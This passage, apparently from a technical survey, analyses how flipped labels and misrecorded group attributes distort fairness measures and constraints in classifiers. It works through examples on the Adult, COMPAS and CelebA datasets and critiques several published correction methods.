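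A simplified version that adjusts only the TPR shows the problem. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women in Adult, and 20% of the group records are flipped. The recorded TPRs are then 59.2% for men and 51.9% for women. The method closes this 7.3-point gap by approving 15% of the refused applicants recorded as women. If the decision-maker knows each applicant's true sex, the women's TPR rises only to 49.1%, and 10.9 points of the original 20 remain. If the records at decision time are as noisy as those in training, some women miss the adjustment, some men receive it, and 13.9 points remain although the recorded gap is zero. A classifier that did not use the group would have a true gap of zero whenever its recorded gap was zero.

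According to Celis and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues studied the case where group attributes are correct at decision time. Lamy and colleagues report that Awasthi and colleagues found conditions under which the adjusted classifier is still approximately fair. Incomplete correction can still be an improvement, as in this example.

### Labels and groups together

Now flip 20% of the labels and, independently, 20% of the group records in Adult. Label flips shrink the difference between the base rates of men and women to 1 − 2ε_y, or 60%, of its size. Group flips then mix the two groups and shrink it again:

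recorded difference = (1 − 2ε_y)(1 − d₁ − d₀) × true difference = 0.6 × 0.548 × 0.199 = 0.065.

A difference of 19.9 points appears as 6.5. Whether the two errors are independent matters only a little here, since the difference would appear as 6.0 if the same 20% of files contained both.

The fairness measures do not all shrink, because label flips can create a gap that group flips then only partly hide. For the example classifier, the gaps in percentage points are:

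| Measure | Clean data | Labels flipped | Groups flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in base rates | 19.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Demographic parity | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 15.9 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Equalised odds | 0 | 15.9 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Predictive rate parity | 28.3 | 17.0 | 12.9 | 7.7 |

With both kinds of noise, the classifier appears to violate equal opportunity and predictive rate parity by about the same amount, with recorded gaps of 7.8 and 7.7 points. The true gaps are zero for equal opportunity and 28.3 points for predictive rate parity. Multiplying the recorded gaps by a single constant cannot recover the true ones. An analyst has to undo the group mixing and the label mixing separately, which requires both flip rates.

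### Correcting the constraint or preparing for the worst

Celis and colleagues do not scale the tolerance. They estimate each true group's rate from the recorded groups and put the limit on the estimates. Take 1,000 people from Adult with 20% of group records flipped. The file lists 392 women, of whom 68.6 on average receive a yes, and 608 men, of whom 140.8 do. The number of true women with a yes is

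(0.8 × 68.6 − 0.2 × 140.8) / 0.6 = 44.5.

The same calculation on the group sizes, (0.8 × 392 − 0.2 × 608) / 0.6, gives 320 women. Dividing 44.5 by 320 gives 13.9%, the women's true rate. Because the method estimates the numerator and denominator of each rate separately, it also works for measures such as predictive rate parity, and it extends to more than two groups.

Celis and colleagues measure fairness as the lowest group rate divided by the highest. A ratio of at least 0.8 corresponds to the "80% rule" of US discrimination law. The example classifier has a true ratio of 0.57, but its ratio on the noisy groups is 0.76.

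They prove that, with high probability, their method finds a classifier that fits the data at least as well as the best truly fair one and misses the fairness target by at most 3δ, where δ is a slack chosen in advance. The probability depends on

λ²δ²n / (60,000M²),

where n is the number of people, λ is a lower bound on the share of the population that belongs to any one group and receives a yes, and M is 1/(1 − 2ε) for two groups with equal flip rates. If λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this quantity reaches 1 only at about 6.7 billion people. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle but promises nothing for a dataset the size of Adult, so its value there has to come from experiments.

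In their experiment on Adult, Celis and colleagues flipped 30% of women's records and 10% of men's, told every method these rates, and repeated the run 50 times. These are the average results for sex:

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Constraint on noisy groups, uncorrected | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Scaled tolerance (Lamy and colleagues), limit 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
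| Scaled tolerance (Lamy and colleagues), limit 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Post-processing (Awasthi and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Corrected constraint (Celis and colleagues), target 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Among the methods that keep accuracy above 0.75, the corrected constraint has the best ratio, but the table makes it look better than it is in two ways. The classifier is no more accurate than refusing everyone, which is right 76% of the time in the full Adult file. Celis and colleagues also computed the ratio on noisy test groups. At their flip rates, a recorded ratio of 0.85 corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.77 if men have the higher rate.

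The 35% accuracy with the scaled tolerance is also suspicious. Refusing everyone satisfies any limit on the demographic parity gap, so the best classifier within the limit would be at least 76% accurate. The failure therefore seems to come from the training procedure, not the tolerance rule.

The results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 for the corrected constraint and 0.24 for the uncorrected one. Celis and colleagues call these figures standard errors, but a ratio between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5, so its standard error over 50 runs cannot exceed about 0.07.

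Robust optimisation assumes only that the recorded group is not too different from the true one, so the flips need not be random. The difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A 2020 method by Serena Wang and co-authors requires the fairness limit to hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded group's. During training, one part of the algorithm searches for the worst of these distributions while the other adjusts the classifier to it.

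When the flips really are random, this protection gives up accuracy to guard against errors many times larger than the flips produce. The total variation distance between the recorded and true men is at most d₁, and between the recorded and true women at most d₀. In Adult at a flip rate of 20%, these bounds place the men's true rate of positive decisions within 10.5 points of the recorded one and the women's within 34.7. The actual differences in the example are 1.1 and 3.6 points. Celis and colleagues add that the 2020 guarantee holds only on average, for a randomised classifier. Choosing at random between an unfair model and an inaccurate one could satisfy it, even though neither model would do so alone.

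*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the robust approach to ranking. It measures unfairness as the largest difference between the overall AUC and the AUC for any pairing of groups, such as high-earning women against low-earning men. On Adult, with 10% to 50% of sex records flipped and three runs at each level, its method had the smallest difference at every level, with 3.3 points at 10% and 3.2 at 50%. The difference for a model trained without a fairness constraint ranged from 7.7 to 8.9 points.

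The robust method's result at the 50% flip rate is hard to attribute to its handling of noise. At that rate the sex records carry no information about anyone's sex, so no method can use them to learn which group is disadvantaged. But the robust method did better there than at any lower rate, and two fairness methods without protection against noise stayed between 3.5 and 3.8 points at every rate. Something other than the group records, perhaps the change in training objective, must account for much of the improvement. The unconstrained model's results also varied by 1.2 points between noise levels, which is more than the robust method's lead over the best competitor at any level.

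### What happened to fairness methods in recent tests

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh et al., 2023) is one empirical comparison of fairness methods under noisy group attributes. Two papers from 2026 measured how much of a method's benefit remains under random flips, and their results look very different.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, used the Adult dataset. In each of 100 runs they drew 20,000 people, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They flipped the recorded sex of 20% of the people in the training set and kept the test data clean. Every method got the same data in each run, so the comparisons are paired. All the methods build on a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a weighted sum of the features. The fairness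 measure is the EO ratio, the smallest group TPR divided by the largest, so 1 means the groups have equal TPRs. They also counted the runs in which a statistical test found a significant difference in TPR between men and women.

| Method | EO ratio, clean | EO ratio, 20% flipped | Runs with a significant TPR difference, clean | Runs with a significant TPR difference, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
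| Plain SVM | 0.833 | 0.833 | 76% | 76% |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.953 | 0.946 | 8% | 13% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.948 | 0.947 | 6% | 8% |
| Constrained risk minimisation | 0.927 | 0.905 | 20% | 33% |
| Reductions method, equal opportunity limit | 0.939 | 0.903 | 12% | 33% |

The plain SVM got the same result both times, as expected, because it does not use the group. The covariance constraint kept 99% of its improvement over the plain SVM, and Dentcheva and Tian's method kept 94%. The reductions method, which repeatedly reweights the training data until the limit holds, kept only 66%. Its average EO ratio was still fairly high at 0.903, but the share of runs with a significant difference nearly tripled.

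Sampling error is one likely reason for the differences between methods. A limit on the TPR uses only the high earners, about 3,350 of the 14,000 training people, and only about 500 of these are women. If about half of the high earners receive a yes, the standard error of the TPR gap is about 2.4 points with clean groups. With flipped groups, the measured gap is about 0.37 of its true size, and correcting for this shrinkage raises the standard error to about 5 points. The covariance constraint limits how strongly the recorded group goes together with the classifier's score. Random flips shrink this covariance only to 1 − 2ε = 0.6 of its true size, which leaves a stronger signal.

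The other test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on it to predict whether a person had been labelled attractive, with gender as the group. Their method, FairSplit, divides the network's internal description of each image into a part for the prediction and a part that absorbs information about gender. The results below are averages over five runs, with the demographic parity gap in percentage points.

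| Training groups | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|
| No fairness training | 52.8 |
| FairSplit, clean groups | 18.3 |
| FairSplit, 10% flipped | 28.3 |
| FairSplit, 30% flipped | 53.1 |
| FairSplit, 50% flipped | 54.0 |
| FairSplit, 30% missing | 28.0 |
| FairSplit, 50% missing | 36.7 |

The gap of 54.0 at 50% flips shows that the group attributes in the test set were clean, because randomly flipping half of them would bring every gap close to zero.

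The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. FairSplit kept 71% of its improvement at 10% flips, and the reductions method kept 66% on Adult at 20%. The studies use different flip rates, data and fairness measures. It still needs explaining why FairSplit loses all of its improvement by 30% flips, while Dentcheva and Tian's method loses almost nothing at 20%.

The effect of flipped groups depends partly on how each method penalises unfairness. FairSplit adds to its training loss a penalty on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero when the network's description carries no information about the group. For two groups, HSIC behaves like a squared covariance, so random flips at rate ε multiply it by (1 − 2ε)². That leaves 64% of the penalty at a flip rate of 10%, but only 16% at 30%. The rest of the loss is unchanged, so the noise acts much like a lower weight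 on fairness. The network's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks people, supports this reading. It was 80.4 with clean groups and rose to 85.5 at 30% flips, slightly above the 84.5 of the network with no fairness training.

Dentcheva and Tian's penalty is proportional to the absolute difference between the groups' risks, not to its square, so random flips at a rate of 20% leave about 60% of it. The gradient of an absolute penalty with respect to the difference also stays the same size as the difference approaches zero, while that of a squared penalty shrinks. Their method also penalizes the difference in risk between high and low earners. Recorded sex affects this second penalty too, because the risk of each class is computed from the risks of its men and women. Mixing the two groups changes their weighted average very little, though, so flips should weaken this penalty less.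 The second penalty may raise the TPR of both sexes, which tends to bring the EO ratio closer to 1.

Flipping the recorded gender also disrupts how FairSplit chooses which parts of the description to set aside. The method compares how much each part varies within the recorded gender groups with how much it varies within the classes. A part that mostly encodes gender varies little within the true groups, but once flips mix the groups, it varies almost as much within them as it does overall, so FairSplit tends to leave it in the prediction. At 30% flips, raising the weight on HSIC about sixfold would restore the penalty's average strength, but it would not correct this choice.

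Missing group attributes did much less damage than wrong ones. FairSplit performed about as well with 30% of the attributes missing as with 10% wrong, because it still learned the main task from people without a recorded group. By these figures, guessing the missing 30% helps only if more than about two thirds of the guesses are right. Lenders who must infer an applicant's race from appearance or surname face a similar choice, although their errors are unlikely to be random.

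## Does a fairness constraint help or harm when the labels are noisy?

A fairness constraint is a limit imposed during training, such as a maximum gap of 2 points between the true positive rates of men and women. The learner checks this limit against the recorded labels, so flipped labels can distort its estimates of both fairness and accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a constraint can recover the classifier that the learner would have found with clean labels. Wang and colleagues proved that a constraint can produce a classifier no better than chance. Each result depends on its own assumptions, which differ mainly in whether the recorded labels include false positives.

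### Flips that only hide positives

Ceccon and colleagues measured how their one-sided flips, which record a fraction f of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives, affect classifiers trained without a fairness constraint. They used seven datasets, two of them of medical images, flipped labels only in the training and validation data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap on clean test data, in percentage points. The last column gives the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features.

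| Dataset and group | f = 0 | f = 20% | f = 80% | f = 100% | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Crime rates of US communities, ethnicity | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
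| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| US employment, ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |

At f = 20%, the increase in the gap was statistically significant for both Adult rows and both sets of images. The gap grew most where the other features reveal the group, because the model could learn to reject the disadvantaged group while treating everyone else as before. In COMPAS and the employment data, the model was less able to tell the groups apart, and the true positive rate fell in both. A small gap in those rows therefore does not mean the flips did little harm.

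On Adult, hiding 20% of high-earning women raised the gap from 8 to 21 points, as did removing every woman from the training data. With 20% of positives hidden, removing the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap in six of the eight rows. Only the 13-point improvement for marital status was larger than the standard deviation, so the other five are weak evidence that leaving a group out is better than including it with bad labels.

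### How equal opportunity can undo the damage

Blum and Stangl asked whether a constraint could repair this kind of error. In their model, each of two groups has its own best classifier, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on true labels. The two classifiers accept the same share of their groups, and each is wrong about any given person with the same probability u, independently of everything else. The groups therefore have equal base rates. The learner has unlimited data, can apply a separate rule to each group, and can always find the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels.

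Let s be the disadvantaged group's share of the population. Some of its members may also be missing from the file, so let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of its true positives and true negatives that remain. A learner that must equalise the recorded TPRs finds the best pair of classifiers if

(1 − s)(1 − 2u) + s[(1 − u)(1 − 2f)β₊ − uβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − s)(1 − 2u) + s[(1 − u)β₋ − u(1 − 2f)β₊] > 0.

The first inequality ensures that refusing everyone does not score better on the recorded data than the best classifier, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. If nobody is missing, the second always holds and the first reduces to 1 − 2u > 2sf(1 − u). If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and u is below one third, both inequalities hold however many positives are hidden or missing, provided some remain.

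Take 1,000 people, 250 of them in the disadvantaged group, with u = 20% and f = 50%. The best classifiers accept half of each group:

| People the best classifiers accept | Truly positive | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 advantaged | 300 | 300 | 75 |
| 125 disadvantaged | 100 | 50 | 75 |

Without a constraint, the learner refuses the 125 disadvantaged people because most of them have negative recorded labels, and this saves 25 recorded errors. Under the constraint, a TPR of zero in one group requires a TPR of zero in the other, so the learner would also have to refuse the 375 advantaged people, which would add 225 recorded errors. The learner therefore keeps the best classifiers for both groups.

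The proof generalises this comparison. The best classifiers satisfy the constraint on the recorded labels because the positives that remain are a random sample of all positives. Blum and Stangl show that any competing pair can be simplified, without adding recorded errors, until it differs from the best pair only by extra refusals or only by extra acceptances, in the same proportion in both groups. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that proportion, so the minimum lies at one of the ends. That leaves three candidates: the best pair, refusing everyone and accepting everyone.

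The advantaged group has to be large enough to outweigh the errors. If the two groups in the example were the same size and more than 75% of the disadvantaged group's positives were hidden, the learner would refuse everyone, which satisfies equal opportunity but is useless.

Sharma and Deshpande showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when u is the same for everyone. They also let u vary from person to person below a ceiling, as long as the base rates stay equal. They argue that hiding positives lowers the recorded probability of a positive label for everyone in the group but keeps people in the same order. The best constrained classifier therefore still uses a cut-off on the true probability. In the model, nobody's true probability lies between u and 1 − u, so every cut-off in that range gives the same decisions.

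Real populations include many people whose probability of a positive label is near one half, and shifting the cut-off changes decisions about them. Sharma and Deshpande address this with a classifier that may abstain for a penalty. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, the same inequalities guarantee that constrained training reproduces its decisions on those cases. The guarantee does not cover the uncertain cases, where the classifier abstains.

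Experiments partly support this. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, applied Blum and Stangl's errors to the training data of Adult, COMPAS and two other real datasets, hiding up to 90% of one group's positives, and averaged the results over five runs. Many fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the errors increased, but two methods that reweight the training data and the reductions method with an equalised odds constraint stayed stable. Plain logistic regression was also fairly stable and often fairer than methods designed for fairness, so a method designed for fairness is not necessarily more robust to hidden positives.

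### Why the choice of constraint matters

Equalised odds fails in Blum and Stangl's model because positives mislabelled as negatives distort the recorded false positive rate (FPR). In the example, the best classifiers have a recorded true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but their recorded FPR is 20% for the advantaged group and 40% for the disadvantaged one. The extra false positives are correct predictions counted as errors because the labels are wrong, so an equalised odds constraint would rule out the best classifiers.

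The size of this effect depends on the base rate. If 20% of Adult's high-earning women were recorded as low earners, a classifier with a true TPR of 60% and a true FPR of 8% in both groups would have a measured FPR gap of only 1.3 points. High earners are so rare among women that the mislabeled ones would make up only a small share of the recorded negatives.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample removes people from the file. If half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing and the base rate is one half, a perfect classifier accepts a third of that group's remaining members and half of the other group. Flipped labels alone change nobody's decision and remove nobody, so the best classifiers still satisfy demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande give a condition for recovery under demographic parity, and with nobody missing it reduces to the same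 inequality as for equal opportunity. (Their condition also holds in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where recovery is impossible if the learner measures parity on the incomplete file. It seems to require measuring parity before anyone drops out.)

Another remedy is to give each recorded positive in the disadvantaged group more weight until the two groups have the same recorded base rate. In the example the weight is 3, so the 50 positives among the 125 acceptable people count as 150 against 75 negatives, and an unconstrained learner accepts them. Blum and Stangl proved that this works when some positives are recorded as negatives or when some are missing from the data, but it can fail when both occur.

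### When false positives enter the record

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns two groups with identical distributions of features and true labels. One group's labels are correct, and every label in the other group flips with the same probability. According to the theorem, requiring equal recorded TPRs leaves only classifiers whose TPR equals their FPR, so their decisions carry no information about the label.

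The printed proof repeats the mistake in Lemma 1, but the conclusion follows from the mixing formulas if the classifier does not use the group. Such a classifier has the same true TPR and FPR in both groups, because the groups are identical. The recorded TPR equals the true TPR in the clean group and is lower by c₁(TPR − FPR) in the noisy group, so the recorded TPRs can be equal only if TPR = FPR. If the constraint lets the recorded TPRs differ by 2 points and c₁ = 20%, the true TPR and FPR can differ by at most 10 points.

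A classifier that uses the group can avoid this. Suppose half of each group is truly positive and 20% of labels flip in the noisy group. The classifier can satisfy the constraint with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in the clean group, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40% in the noisy group, because the noisy group's TPR measured on the noisy labels is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. These decisions are still informative, but the constraint has created a true TPR gap of 10 points between otherwise identical groups. In Blum and Stangl's case, by contrast, separate rules for each group allow the learner to recover the best classifiers.

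To test the theorem on Adult, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels, kept men's labels correct, and trained one classifier without a constraint and one constrained to have equal TPR across the two groups.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPR | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| FPR | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
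| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy for men by 7.4 points, although all their labels were correct. The accuracies fit Adult's base rates only if "positive" means earning $50,000 or less, the reverse of the coding used for Adult so far. The FPR is then the share of high earners whom the classifier misclassifies as low earners. With the constraint, the classifier identified only 16% of high-earning men, down from 53% without it. Its 73.0% accuracy for men is little better than the 69% from classifying every man as a low earner.

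The theorem explains little of this loss. About nine in ten women are low earners, so even with 30% of labels flipped, only about 5% of the women recorded as low earners are actually high earners. By the mixing formula, the recorded TPR gap was about 2.5 points for the unconstrained classifier and about 2.7 for the constrained one. A 2.5-point gap should have needed only a small adjustment, so something else, perhaps the training procedure, must have caused much of the loss.

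A second experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They again flipped only women's labels, but imposed equalised odds with a 2-point tolerance and averaged five runs. Without flips, the largest true gap in TPR or FPR was 0.5 points and overall accuracy was 83.8%. At flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the gap was 3.9, 3.8, 7.2 and 5.1 points, and accuracy fell gradually to 79.6%. At 30%, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with about 78% for the equal TPR classifier in the table. The classifier did not collapse at any flip rate, but the true gap exceeded the 2-point tolerance whenever labels were flipped.

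### Equal flip rates and apparent fairness

Equal flip rates across groups protect an equalised odds constraint only when the groups' base rates also match. In the earlier Adult counterexample to Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2, 20% of all labels were flipped and the recorded rates were identical for men and women, but the true TPRs were 43% for men and 73% for women. The true FPRs were 6% and 8%, so nearly all of the disparity was in the TPR. If women had had the same base rate as men, both true TPRs would have been 43% and the recorded rates would have been right about fairness.

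A learner can satisfy this constraint by separating high from low earners much better among women than among men, or by separating them less well for everyone. The constraint can also reject classifiers that are truly fair. At the same flip rate, a limit of 5 points rules out any classifier whose true TPR and FPR are the same for both sexes but differ from each other by more than about 16 points.

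### Matching the constraint to the errors

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022, *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*) studied a firm that accepts people whose score exceeds a cut-off for their group. They proved that when some of the disadvantaged group's positives are labelled negative in the training data, constraints on demographic parity and equal TPR still hold on clean data, but an equal FPR constraint does not. The other rows of this table come from the mixing formulas. "Yes" means that a classifier that meets the constraint on the recorded labels also meets it on the true labels. Group membership is correct throughout, and nobody is missing from the data.

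| Errors in the labels | Demographic parity | Equal TPR | Equal FPR | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some disadvantaged positives recorded as negative | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Some advantaged negatives recorded as positive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same flip rates in both groups, equal base rates | Yes | Only with equal FPR | Only with equal TPR | Yes |
| Same flip rates in both groups, different base rates | Yes | No | No | No |

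A fairness constraint can help even if the learner doesn't find the best classifier. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, some qualified members of the disadvantaged group are labelled unqualified. This makes the group look less qualified, so a firm without a constraint raises that group's cut-off and leaves the other group's unchanged. A constraint ties the two cut-offs together, so the errors in one group's labels also affect decisions about the other. In some of their experiments, the firm's payoff was nevertheless higher with the constraint than without it. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraint keeps the firm from fitting the faulty labels too closely.

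Recovering the best classifier requires an assumption about the true labels that the biased data alone cannot confirm. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) compares two such assumptions. The first is that all groups have the same base rate. The second is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, which allows base rates to differ when the groups' features differ. If the second is true and the first is not, forcing equal shares of positive decisions across groups can exclude the best classifier. The paper derives properties that the biased data must have under each combination of assumption and error, so an analyst can at least reject any combination that does not fit the data.

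Blum and Stangl's guarantee assumes equal base rates. If women in the Adult dataset truly earned over $50,000 as often as men, the survey would have had to record about 64% of high-earning women as low earners. Income reports are unlikely to be that wrong, so the guarantee does not cover the real Adult labels, even though experimenters can flip those labels in the way the theorem describes.

The assumption is easier to defend for some arrest records. Blum and Stangl point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If police also rarely arrest the innocent, recorded positives are nearly all true, and an equal opportunity constraint on arrests remains valid despite the unrecorded offences. An equalised odds constraint does not, because unrecorded offences distort the recorded FPR, as in the earlier COMPAS calculation.

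## Can noisy labels be corrected, and what must be known to do it?

An analyst who knows how often labels flip can remove the effect of the flips, on average, from both the training loss and the fairness constraint. The correction adds random variation, and analysts can rarely estimate the flip rates from noisy data alone.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues replaced the loss on each recorded label with a weighted combination of the losses on both labels. If positives flip with probability ρ₊ and negatives with probability ρ₋, the corrected loss for a person recorded as positive is

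[(1 − ρ₋) × (loss if positive) − ρ₊ × (loss if negative)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

For a person recorded as negative, the two labels and the two flip rates swap places. When every label flips with probability 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 on the recorded label and −0.2/0.6 = −1/3 on its opposite.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is then 4/3 for a decision that disagrees with the record and −1/3 for one that agrees. A wrong decision disagrees with the record 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. For a correct decision, the average is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. Clean labels would give the same values. The same cancellation works for any loss, including logistic loss, so the correction also works on Long and Servedio's four-example dataset.

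The losses for disagreeing and agreeing with a noisy label differ by 1/(1 − 2ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The table shows how this affects the estimated error rate of a classifier that misclassifies 15% of people.

| Flip rate ε | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Standard error with 1,000 people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 |
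| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 7.8 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 15.8 |

Negative weights cause a further problem for flexible models. At ε = 0.2, the corrected logistic loss for a recorded positive equals the ordinary loss minus a third of the person's score, so it falls without bound as the score rises. A model that can memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering the total loss by fitting the flipped labels with growing confidence. Training needs some limit on the model, such as a penalty on large parameters.

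Wang and colleagues apply the formula with each group's own flip rates. When 30% of women's labels flip and no men's do, the corrected weights for women are 1.75 and −0.75. Their difference, 2.5, exactly offsets the 40% weight that mistakes about women carry without correction.

### Correcting the constraint

A fairness constraint on error rates needs its own correction. Solving the mixing formulas for the true rates gives, within each group,

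TPR = [(1 − c₀) × noisy TPR − c₁ × noisy FPR] / (1 − c₁ − c₀),

FPR = [(1 − c₁) × noisy FPR − c₀ × noisy TPR] / (1 − c₁ − c₀).

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 women from Adult with 20% of labels flipped, the file lists 268.2 as high earners, and the example classifier gives 68.7 of them a yes. The file lists the other 731.8 as low earners, and 70.4 of them get a yes. The number of true high earners with a yes is (0.8 × 68.7 − 0.2 × 70.4)/0.6 = 68.2, and the number of true high earners is (0.8 × 268.2 − 0.2 × 731.8)/0.6 = 113.6. Dividing the first by the second recovers the true TPR of 60%. The correction also magnifies sampling error, turning one point of error in the noisy TPR into 3.1 points for women and 1.7 for men.

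Wang and colleagues derive the constraint they pair with their corrected loss from their faulty Lemma 1, so the constraint mixes the noisy rates a second time instead of separating them. For the example classifier, it gives a TPR of 35.9% for men and 22.4% for women. This false gap of 13.5 points is only slightly smaller than the 15.9 points without correction.

### Peer loss

Peer loss requires less knowledge of the flip rates. For each person, it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts α times the loss on one random person's features paired with another random person's label. The subtracted term measures how often decisions would disagree with the labels if the two were unrelated.

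The example classifier is wrong about 11.6% of women in Adult, and pairing its predictions with labels at random would produce 22.1% mismatches. With α = 1, its peer loss is the first figure minus the second, or −10.5 points. At ε = 0.2, these figures become 27.0% and 33.3%, and the peer loss becomes −6.3 points, 60% of its clean value. In general, flips multiply the peer loss of every classifier by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Within one group, the best classifier by this measure therefore stays the best, and the learner does not need to know the flip rates.

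With several groups, the learner must divide each group's loss by its own 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, or the noisier group will count for less. With α = 1, minimizing peer loss favors a large difference between TPR and FPR, which matches the goal of accuracy only when positives and negatives are equally common. Otherwise, the right α depends on the true base rate. Wang and colleagues instead tried values from 0 to 2 on a held-out tenth of the training data, and 0.3 worked best on Adult.

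They tested both approaches on Adult after flipping between 15% and 55% of labels, depending on sex and true label. All methods had a 2-point limit on the equalised odds gap. The results are averages over five runs with clean test labels.

| Training | Equalised odds gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.5 | 83.8% |
| Noisy labels, uncorrected | 8.4 | 76.1% |
| Corrected loss, true flip rates | 1.5 | 81.2% |
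| Corrected loss, estimated flip rates | 1.4 | 76.0% |
| Peer loss, true flip rates | 1.2 | 77.0% |
| Peer loss, estimated flip rates | 1.7 | 75.1% |

The gaps shrink, but three of the four corrected classifiers are about as accurate as refusing everyone, and a classifier that gives almost everyone the same decision has almost no gap anyway. The flip rates for men add up to 90%, so the corrected loss divides by 0.1. This helps explain why accuracy varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points even when the learner knew the true rates.

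In a milder test, where only women's labels were flipped, the corrected loss did not reduce the gap at flip rates of 10% and 20%. Peer loss reduced it from about 4 points to about 1.5. The faulty constraint may be one reason the corrected loss did not help.

### Estimating the flip rates

If a person's true label is positive with probability η, the recorded label is positive with probability ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η. This probability is ρ₋ for someone certain to be negative (η = 0) and 1 − ρ₊ for someone certain to be positive (η = 1). If the data include people close to both extremes, known as anchor points, the lowest and highest probabilities of a positive recorded label give estimates of both flip rates.

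Without anchor points, ordinary uncertainty looks like label noise. Suppose the most promising women in a file have a 70% chance of being high earners. At ε = 0.2, the record lists 62% of them as high earners. An analyst who assumes they are all high earners will estimate that 38% of positives flip, almost twice the true rate.

Wang and colleagues use a technique called confident learning. They train a classifier on the noisy labels and compute, for each group and label, the average probability the classifier gives that label among people recorded as having it. They presume that anyone in the group whose probability is above this average truly has the label, and compare these presumed labels with the recorded ones to estimate the flip rates. The technique has the same weakness, because it treats the presumed label of everyone above the average as certain.

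In their test on Adult without added noise, using estimated flip rates made both accuracy and fairness worse, because the methods were correcting errors that mostly did not exist. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% for the corrected loss and 81.2% for peer loss, and the equalised odds gap rose from 0.5 points to 3.5 and 3.8 respectively.

If all labels flip at the same rate, a wrong estimate of the flip rate does little harm to accuracy, because the corrected loss ranks classifiers in the same order for any assumed rate below one half. When rates differ, Wang and colleagues prove that the extra training loss is at most proportional to the error in the estimates. Fairness measures are far more sensitive to such errors. The example classifier has a true TPR of 60% for both sexes, and the true flip rate is 20%.

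| Assumed flip rate | Corrected TPR, men | Corrected TPR, women | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 25.6% | 15.9 |
| 15% | 52.5% | 40.5% | 12.0 |
| 18% | 56.6% | 49.5% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 22% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 14.9, in women's favour |
| 25% | 73.0% | 187% | Impossible |

A two-point error in the flip rate creates a gap of 7 to 15 points. Because the last row is impossible, an analyst who trusts the uniform model can reject any flip rate above about 23%.

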